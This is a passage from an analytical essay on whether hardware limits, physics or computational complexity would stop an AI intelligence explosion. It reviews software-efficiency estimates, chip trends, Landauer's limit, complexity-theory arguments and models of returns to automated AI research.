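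Gains from data are also limited, because filtering the same web pages can't keep producing improvements. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

### Five kinds of progress

Byrnes combines these explanations in a breakdown of how language models have improved since about 2018:

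| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Less than 10-fold, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction |
| Longer inputs | Ways to use less memory for each token | Very important, but no figure |
| Fitting software to chips | Faster code, less precise numbers | Perhaps 20-fold over a crude first version, or 3-fold over one that engineers have worked on for many months |
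| Data | Expert writing, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but no figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Training on human ratings, long reasoning, images, tools | Not applicable |

He gets the first estimate by multiplying three factors. Mixture-of-experts might give a 3-fold gain, five smaller changes in the MIT study less than 1.5-fold together, and other tricks perhaps 2-fold, which makes 9-fold in total. The 2-fold figure is a guess, and the 3-fold figure could be much too low for large models, given the newer studies that Forethought cites.

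Fixed hardware would affect these kinds of progress differently. Fitting software to chips has a limit, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed or store a number in less than one bit. But engineers now redo much of this work whenever new chips arrive, and they could stop if the chips stayed the same. Better data and new kinds of training don't obviously require larger runs.

Reinforcement learning may still need a minimum scale. A model learns from its successes, so one that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. Forethought reports that small models also stop improving much earlier than large ones under this training. Companies with today's hardware are already well past the minimum for many tasks, but harder tasks may require more scale.

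Drawing a broader lesson from his breakdown, Byrnes thinks researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do with the available data and hardware, and that the really large gains come from new approaches. If so, software progress on fixed hardware would slow until someone found a successor to the transformer, and could then be sudden. He doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence for this view.

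### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a practical test, because US export controls limited its access to the best chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800 chips, while Llama's took 30.8 million, or 11 times as many, on the more powerful H100.

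DeepSeek relied on mixture-of-experts, less precise arithmetic and a method that stores less information about earlier text. Its success shows that a company can build a leading model with much less hardware than its rivals use. But 2.8 million chip-hours still equals 2,000 chips running for nearly two months, and that figure excludes all the earlier experiments. The comparison with Llama 3.1-405B also makes DeepSeek look especially efficient, since Meta is thought to have used its compute inefficiently.

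Josephson argues that the methods that helped DeepSeek most were "compute-dependent", a term he and his colleagues at the University of Chicago use for innovations that help only in large training runs and may even do harm in small ones. Compute-independent innovations help in small runs too. The team tested several innovations on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, and three compute-independent ones together gave a 3.5-fold gain. One of the three, FlashAttention, reduces running time rather than the number of operations.

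Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, is an example of a compute-dependent innovation. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was rarely a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson estimates, from such cases and a review of earlier research, that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of all past efficiency gains.

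That estimate depends on counting the transformer as compute-dependent, and the MIT experiments suggest that it doesn't fit the definition. The transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny amount of compute. Its full benefit required large hardware, but researchers could have seen its advantage in small runs. If hardware stops growing, such a method would be much easier to find than one that shows no benefit in small runs. Josephson's team also didn't test the innovations at several scales, so it classified them largely by which models had used them.

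DeepSeek-V3 is also a useful check on the highest estimates of software progress. It came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold gain each year would make its software about a million times as efficient. Ho finds that hard to believe, since the two designs aren't so different. A generous estimate from the figures above is

1.33 (small components) × 10 (Chinchilla balance) × 20 (mixture-of-experts) × 12 (data) ≈ 3,200,

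or about 3.8-fold a year. The true product is probably lower, because savings overlap and the factor for data comes from small models. A rate of 10-fold a year therefore can't describe the whole period, though it could describe recent years, when reasoning training added gains that this sum leaves out. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the 3,200 comes from the Chinchilla balance and mixture-of-experts, the two changes whose savings grow with the size of the training run.

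## Do physics or computational complexity set a ceiling near human ability?

Even without a hardware freeze, AI can't improve forever, because chips need energy and every calculation takes at least one step. Almost everyone accepts this, but the hardware-limit argument holds only if the ceiling is near human ability. Its defenders have argued that it is, based on the physics of chips and on computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how fast problems get harder as they get larger.

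### Dettmers's forecast

Dettmers set out the case from physics in December 2025, in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. It has four steps:

1. Moving data costs more than calculating with it. A processor must fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and Dettmers puts the cost of fetching at the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with movement. Engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, he writes, but they couldn't supply it with numbers fast enough.
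2. GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then, chipmakers have relied on features they can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory and shorter numbers (16 bits, then 8, then 4). Dettmers, who has done research on the best number formats, thinks that any further change will save memory only by slowing the arithmetic, or the reverse.
3. Equal steps in capability take ever larger multiples of computation. While chips improved exponentially, developers could pay for each step at a roughly constant price. Now each step costs far more than the last.
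4. Better design of whole racks of chips will help until 2026 or perhaps 2027. Developers therefore have one or two years of scaling left before further gains become physically infeasible.

Dettmers thinks a superintelligence would face the same limits. He considers the transformer close to the best design that physics allows, so even a very capable AI would find little to improve.

The third step agrees with the scaling laws, which imply that halving a model's avoidable error takes about 49 times the compute. *The Price of Progress* also finds that much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. The second and fourth steps are easier to dispute.

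### Chips and models since then

Dan Fu, who leads the low-level GPU software team at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu also called current models a "lagging indicator" because developers had trained them on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had not yet produced any models.

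Perfect use of the chips would make training at most five times as fast, which equals about 18 months of software progress at a factor of 3 a year. Engineers won't get all of that, because chips often sit idle waiting for data, as Dettmers points out. But software can reduce the waiting. For example, FlashAttention, which Fu worked on, speeds up transformers by moving less data to and from memory.

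Whether GPUs peaked in 2018 depends partly on how one measures them. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts performance on 32-bit numbers, and notes that AI training now typically uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster. Such a chart therefore misses much of the progress that matters for AI. Counting raw operations overstates progress, because a chip scores higher simply by using shorter numbers.

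Epoch AI avoids both problems by counting bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. It estimates that performance per dollar, measured this way, has grown 49% a year since 2023, so shorter numbers alone can't explain the growth.

NVIDIA's main product of 2026, a rack of 72 GPUs called Vera Rubin NVL72, brought a larger jump. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*, its rated speed with 4-bit numbers is 5 times that of the previous generation for running models and 3.5 times for training them. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), of the chip newsletter SemiAnalysis, report early tests on the model DeepSeek R1 in which the new rack did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt and 5 times as much per dollar as its predecessor. NVIDIA advertises a tenfold gain per megawatt from another company's test, but it has a financial interest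 in promoting a high figure.

At least for companies that run models, these gains contradict Dettmers's claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully. But the gains come partly from 4-bit numbers and rack design, the two sources of improvement he expected to run out, so they don't refute his whole forecast. The next generation of racks will be a better test of it.

Dettmers also suggested that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau, but AI's results in mathematics in 2026 don't look like one. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture impressive, even though he doubts that AI will settle the hardest question in his field. Such results show that capability kept rising, but they don't show how much of the rise came from larger training runs.

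The essay also contains evidence that is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that hardware sets a ceiling on ability. Dettmers notes that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reached frontier performance with few resources, and warns that software advances could turn the big laboratories' hardware into a liability. In January 2026 he described a method for training coding agents that his own team had built, starting with 32 GPUs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way could match or beat the larger model that had generated its training data when both worked on a company's private code. This is mostly catch-up progress, since the larger model had to exist first.

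Dettmers disagrees with other researchers partly over the definition of AGI. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he thinks robots will have limited impact because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Even if he is right about robots, that would not limit AI's ability at mathematics, programming or AI research.

### Landauer's limit

Physics does set a firm limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

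E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature,

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, because 16 go in and 8 come out. Allowing a little more for the steps in between gives about 10 erased bits per operation, and so a limit of

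3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make this calculation in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They estimate that current chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement. The gap is wider for 16-bit numbers. In *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman reports that NVIDIA's H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, about a ten-millionth of the limit if each operation erases 20 bits. At Rahman's rate of 40% a year, a 3-million-fold improvement would take about 44 years.

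Engineers probably can't reduce a computer's energy use to the theoretical minimum for erasing information because, as Cannell argued, reliable circuits need more energy than that. A reversible computer, which never erases information, could in principle use less than this minimum, but nobody has built a practical one for AI.

### How much room is left?

Davidson and his co-authors, writing for Forethought, estimate how much AI could improve before it reaches physical limits on software, chip technology and chip production. They measure this improvement in effective compute and call their work a rough research note.

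One estimate of how far software could improve compares the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs as a person grows up with an assumed 10²⁹ FLOP to train GPT-6, which is 100,000 times as much. If each operation were as useful in the model as in a person, software could improve at least 100,000-fold before it learned as efficiently as the brain.

They expect software could also do better than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, the data they learn from could be much better, and evolution had to build the brain under biological constraints. The note allows another 4 to 12 factors of ten for these advantages, for a total of 9 to 17. At the midpoint of 13, software alone could multiply effective compute by 10¹³.

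Some evidence supports the first part of this estimate, but the second is mostly judgement. If the largest training runs of late 2026 use about 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap to the brain is a factor of 1,000 instead of 100,000. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power puts the gap anywhere from 10 to 100,000. Even a sceptic who thinks software can never beat the brain should expect a gain of that size, unless the brain's evolved starting point is too hard to copy.

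Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips made with current methods could still become about 200 times as energy-efficient. A new kind of chip that approached Landauer's limit would bring the total improvement to about a millionfold.

For chip production, they ask how much energy AI could use. AI chips now take 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could grow about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could multiply the economy's energy supply by about 3,000. Together that gives

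100 × 3,000 = 300,000.

Collecting all of the sun's output in space would add another factor of a billion.

| What improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | 10¹³ |
| Software and chip technology | 10¹⁹ |
| Both, plus chip production with energy captured on Earth | 10²⁴ |
| Both, plus chip production with all the sun's energy | 10³³ |

These figures leave out money, regulation and construction time, so they don't show how fast AI will improve. They also measure effective compute, not capability. If Dettmers is right that equal gains need exponentially more resources, a factor of 10¹³ gives only 13 equal steps, one for each tenfold increase. But at 11 ECI points per step, the lower estimate given earlier, that would add 143 points, about seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far, but diminishing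 returns alone don't put the ceiling close to today's models.

### Do hard problems make extra intelligence useless?

The argument from complexity doesn't depend on chips. A salesman who must visit 10 cities and return home has 181,440 possible routes. With 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Checking every route soon becomes impractical as cities are added, and a much faster computer can handle only a few more cities.

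The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to AI that designs better AI. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the AI's own level, so Naam thinks progress would fizzle out.

The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An AI can copy itself, Gwern points out, so it can always produce a mind with 100% of its own intelligence, and the 70% can't be literally true. A more sensible reading is that each further gain takes more computation, in which case the AI can use more computation. Gwern also restates the general argument as a chain of premises:

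1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to the hard classes of problem.
2. Anyone can solve such problems only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If any of these premises is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, and Gwern thinks each of them is false or doubtful.

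The first two rely on results about the worst case, and typical cases are often much easier. Programs have found the best possible route through 85,900 cities, although there are far too many possible routes to check each one. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar result for neural networks, a 1992 proof by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. They showed that deciding whether a network with only two hidden units can fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Developers still train networks with billions of parameters, because real data has structure and they don't need a perfect fit.

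An agent can also settle for an approximate answer. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Naam's main example was chemistry, including protein folding. Simulating the physics exactly is still infeasible for most proteins, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of many of them after learning from known protein shapes.

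People can sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, if a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way by sight, the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Fortnow argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people would expect if every problem with easily checked answers were also easy to solve. Cryptography is the main exception, because cryptographers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case.

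The third premise doesn't distinguish between the rates at which work can grow with the size of the problem, n. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, a computer 1,000 times as fast can add only about 10 to n in the same time. If it grows as n², the same computer can handle problems about 32 times as large. Returns diminish in both cases, but only exponential growth fits the argument.

Gwern uses chess to show how a modest advantage can have large effects. Magnus Carlsen, possibly the best human player ever, reached a peak Elo rating of 2882. The program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The Elo formula gives Komodo's expected score per game as

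1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94.

If Komodo wins each game with a probability of 0.94, it wins at least three games out of five with a probability of

0.94⁵ + 5 × 0.94⁴ × 0.06 + 10 × 0.94³ × 0.06² ≈ 0.998.

Small improvements in choosing each move add up to a 94% chance of winning a game, and that becomes a 99.8% chance of winning the match. The calculation ignores draws, which are common in chess, but small advantages would still add up if it included them. Many real contests also give most of the reward to whoever is slightly better. A delivery company that saves 1% or 2% on its routes can gain a lot when its profit margin is only a few per cent.

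Other activities reward small advantages much less. A slightly better weather forecast, for example, may be worth only slightly more. Gwern's replies show that complexity doesn't prove, in general, that AI must stay weak, but they don't establish that more intelligence brings large gains in every field. Gwern concludes that complexity classes are of little use for judging what people or AI can do.

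### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and her co-authors go further than Naam. They argue that building a human-like mind by machine learning is itself one of the hard problems. In their formal version, an engineer receives samples of situations paired with what people do in them, and must find a program no longer than K that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

- A(s) is what the program does in situation s.
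- B_s is the set of things people might do in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random guess would be human-like.
- ε(n) is a small margin above chance, where n measures how complex the situations are. It may shrink as n grows, but not exponentially fast.

This is a very low standard. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random guess is human-like 1% of the time, and the program has to do only slightly better. The engineer's method doesn't even have to succeed every time. van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless argue that no efficient method exists, by connecting the task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance:

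1. The puzzle provides samples of binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable.
2. Suppose the engineer had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour. Give it the puzzle's samples, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
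3. Run the method several times and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect predictor exists. If not, none does.
4. This would solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, so the engineer's method can't exist.

They conclude that current AI systems, however impressive they seem, are "decoys" that differ from people in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because assembling the pieces would be intractable too.

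In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in the second step. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof gives the method samples from the puzzle, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could fail on the puzzle and still learn human behaviour well.

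Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. If "photographs and labels" replaces "situations and behaviours", the proof implies that no program can learn to classify the ImageNet photographs, although neural networks have classified them well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than a certain level. The mistake resembles calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because SAT is hard in general, when many formulas have a structure that makes them easy.

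Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be as artificial as predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, which no person could learn to do either. A successful repair would also need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others, which could happen to suit human behaviour.

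Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. Van Rooij's team has shown that no efficient method can learn every pattern that computers can generate, even slightly better than chance. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable patterns are unlearnable, so we can conclude little about people in particular from this result. Guerzhoy has not shown, or claimed to show, that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a program can exist without anyone having a practical way to find it, so their criticism of people who call AGI inevitable still stands.

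They also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their definition. That is hard to believe for written language. A model the size of Chinchilla typically gives a probability of about 14% to the token a person actually wrote next, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. They could answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, which no single test can settle.

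Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue for impossibility without using this proof. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture, and that machines can't have the models they would need to act intelligently in open-ended environments. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because developers may train on the test questions or tune their models to the tests. Benchmarks can mislead in this way, but that doesn't explain how AI has solved mathematical problems that had no known answer. Their main argument also sets too high a standard for machines, since people act intelligently in a complicated world without an exact model of it.

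### Why would a ceiling be near the human level?

Dettmers argues that energy limits human intelligence, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her body couldn't supply enough energy if human brains were any larger. He also writes that digital computation is close to the same limits. But a data centre gets its power from the grid, so the limit on human brains gives no reason to expect a limit on AI at a similar level of ability.

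The limits from computational complexity apply equally to people and machines, but one can be closer to them than the other. The complexity of Go and chess did not stop programs from surpassing the best human players. Go is formally at least as hard as the traveling salesman problem, yet programs now play it so much better than people that a human partner adds nothing to their play. In chess, the program Komodo was rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen in 2016.

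Van Rooij's theorem, even if repaired, would limit how closely AI can resemble people, not how capable it can become. Under its definition, a chess program that finds a winning move no person would play is not human-like.

Naam's argument that progress would eventually fizzle out also doesn't show where it would stop. As Gwern notes, Good's intelligence explosion requires only that improvement continue well past the human level before it ends, not that intelligence grow without limit.

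## When would self-improving software accelerate on fixed hardware?

If the ceiling is far above human ability, AI systems that do AI research have plenty of room to improve their own software. Whether they would improve it faster and faster depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this with an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings of efficiency take 6 and 18 papers, they last 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months,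 and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles each time, so progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The growth condition

The general version uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research of any kind:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
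- L is the amount of research labour.
- λ is at most 1. It is below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice as much progress.
- β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

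With a constant number of human researchers, L stays the same while A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows down. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what changes when AI does the research. A fixed amount of compute C can run a number of AI researchers proportional to the efficiency of their software, so L = C × A. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

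If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. This is the same as saying that the returns to research,

r = λ/β,

are greater than 1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. If human researchers have been improving software at a steady rate, L^λ × A^(−β) must have stayed constant, so λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. This makes r the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

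The difference between λ and β determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. That is 0.87 times as long if λ − β is 0.2, and 1.15 times as long if it is −0.2. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes 100 days:

| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
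| Second doubling | 87 days | 100 days | 115 days |
| Third doubling | 76 days | 100 days | 132 days |
| Eleventh doubling | 25 days | 100 days | 400 days |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 579 days | 1,000 days | 2,018 days |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. Even when progress slows, it reaches that level in five and a half years with no new chips.

The model's AI researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and suggests it might be a lower bound. The model also assumes that research depends only on labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute, growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas become easier to find.

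### Why real progress can't reach infinity

When each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite:

100 / (1 − 0.87055) ≈ 773 days.

Taken literally, the equation predicts infinitely efficient software a little over two years after the start. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The equation can still describe a large part of the rise well, just as an exponential curve describes a population's growth until food runs out.

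The acceleration must eventually end because there is a physical limit to what software can do with a given amount of hardware. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero because further research yields smaller and smaller improvements. Progress starts slowing as soon as r drops below 1, which could happen well before software reaches the limit.

Each round of the feedback loop also takes time, because an AI system has to find an improvement and developers may then have to train a new model before that improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time and proves that it must shrink towards zero for growth to reach infinity on a finite date. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however large each improvement is. Growth could still be faster than exponential. For example, if dA/dt equals A × log A, the growth rate keeps rising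 but A never becomes infinite.

Eth and Davidson reply that training runs could get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish each run in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They expect retraining to delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it. This is plausible over a few generations, but a company still has to test and deploy each model, and better training methods don't automatically speed up those steps.

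### How large is r?

Eth and Davidson collect estimates of r from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They trust the figure for image recognition most, because that field is closest to modern AI. The last figure is very rough. It is a typical yearly improvement in algorithms, 28%, divided by the 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

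These numbers mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for new abilities and better post-training, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more hardware every year, which would not happen in an explosion on fixed hardware.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make similar adjustments one at a time:

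- They start from 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements in post-training.
- They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They lower it to 1.7, because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware.
- They lower it to 1.2, because they expect people to have found many of the easier improvements by 2030.

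Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Only the figure they started from is a statistical estimate, and it comes from programs that classify images.

The cut from 3 to 1.7 has some independent support. Davidson and Houlden got it by comparing a doubling time of 9 months for image recognition as a whole with 16 months at a fixed level of ability. Forethought derived doubling times of 7 and 13 months for language models from the MIT experiments, which give a very similar ratio.

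Tadepalli argues that a single r is too simple, and separates efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, from capability, which determines what share of research tasks AI can do at all. No number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, but the simple model assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can do anything a brilliant one can.

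Returns to efficiency and returns to capability must both be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of AI researchers wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). The capability figure relies on METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring the speed of software progress better would therefore do more to settle the question than measuring anything else in the model better.

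### How much progress would fit into a year?

Even with r above 1, software might improve only slightly faster each month, or the acceleration might end quickly. Davidson and Houlden simulate software progress after AI can do all AI research, with no new hardware and no pauses for safety checks or regulation. They assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

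Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. A simple calculation gives 15, because 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 2.8, and 30 times the thinking speed multiplies it by a further 5.5. Five AI researchers they surveyed gave direct estimates averaging about 10. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below both figures to be cautious.

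They also assume that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it reaches its limits. The simulations gave these results:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A "year's worth" here means the progress that hardware and software together have recently produced in a year, about a tenfold rise in effective compute. Three years' worth is about a thousandfold rise. At the lower estimate of 11 ECI points per tenfold rise, that would add about 33 points, more than one and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

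Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, each doubling at first takes about 97% (2^(−0.05)) as long as the last, so progress accelerates very gently. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If software can become at most 10^11 times as efficient, progress starts to slow once it is about 70 times as efficient as at the start.

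For the same reason, AI research could still move fast enough to do harm if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months.

The size of the initial jump is important but uncertain. Davidson and Houlden point out that weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and found many of the easy improvements, leaving fewer for the systems in their simulation. But when they tested a version with a gradual build-up, they got roughly the same results. They put little faith in the specific numbers and consider their estimate of how far software could improve especially uncertain.

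### How close is today's feedback loop?

All these forecasts start from AI that can do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the present loop, in which people still do much of the work, is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Their condition is that the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

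(returns to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The returns to research are the same r as before. In the simple model, research labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. When AI can do only part of the work, the product of those two terms can be less than 1.

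Cunningham and colleagues fill in the terms as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
2. They use their slope of 6.5 ECI points per 2.72-fold increase in training compute, and assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute. They define capability as e^ECI, so the elasticity is 6.5.
3. The remaining term, research effort gained from capability, therefore has to be at least 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15.

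For self-improving software to accelerate on fixed hardware, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

The best available comparison gives a lower number. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In a survey for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

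ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because the engineers probably overestimated the benefit and their work is only one input to research. The product of the three elasticities is then at most 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6.

They expect the gain per point to rise, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide this rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, it would have been about 17% per point, above the threshold.

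The threshold is uncertain too. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research inputs still triple, the returns to research are about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 7% per point, so a real gain of 9% would be enough. If compute adds only 5 ECI points per 2.72-fold increase, as the comparison within Llama families suggests, the threshold rises to 20%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If progress did not speed up to match, the returns to research have fallen. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop can't yet sustain itself, and it doesn't rule out that the loop soon will.

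Even if the product rises above 1, it may not stay there. Suppose AI can speed up only the calculations that take half of a training program's running time. Even cutting their time to zero would only double the program's overall speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect similar "growth spurts" in research, in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to check, and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere. They also think AI could get faster at improving algorithms without getting faster at most other useful work.

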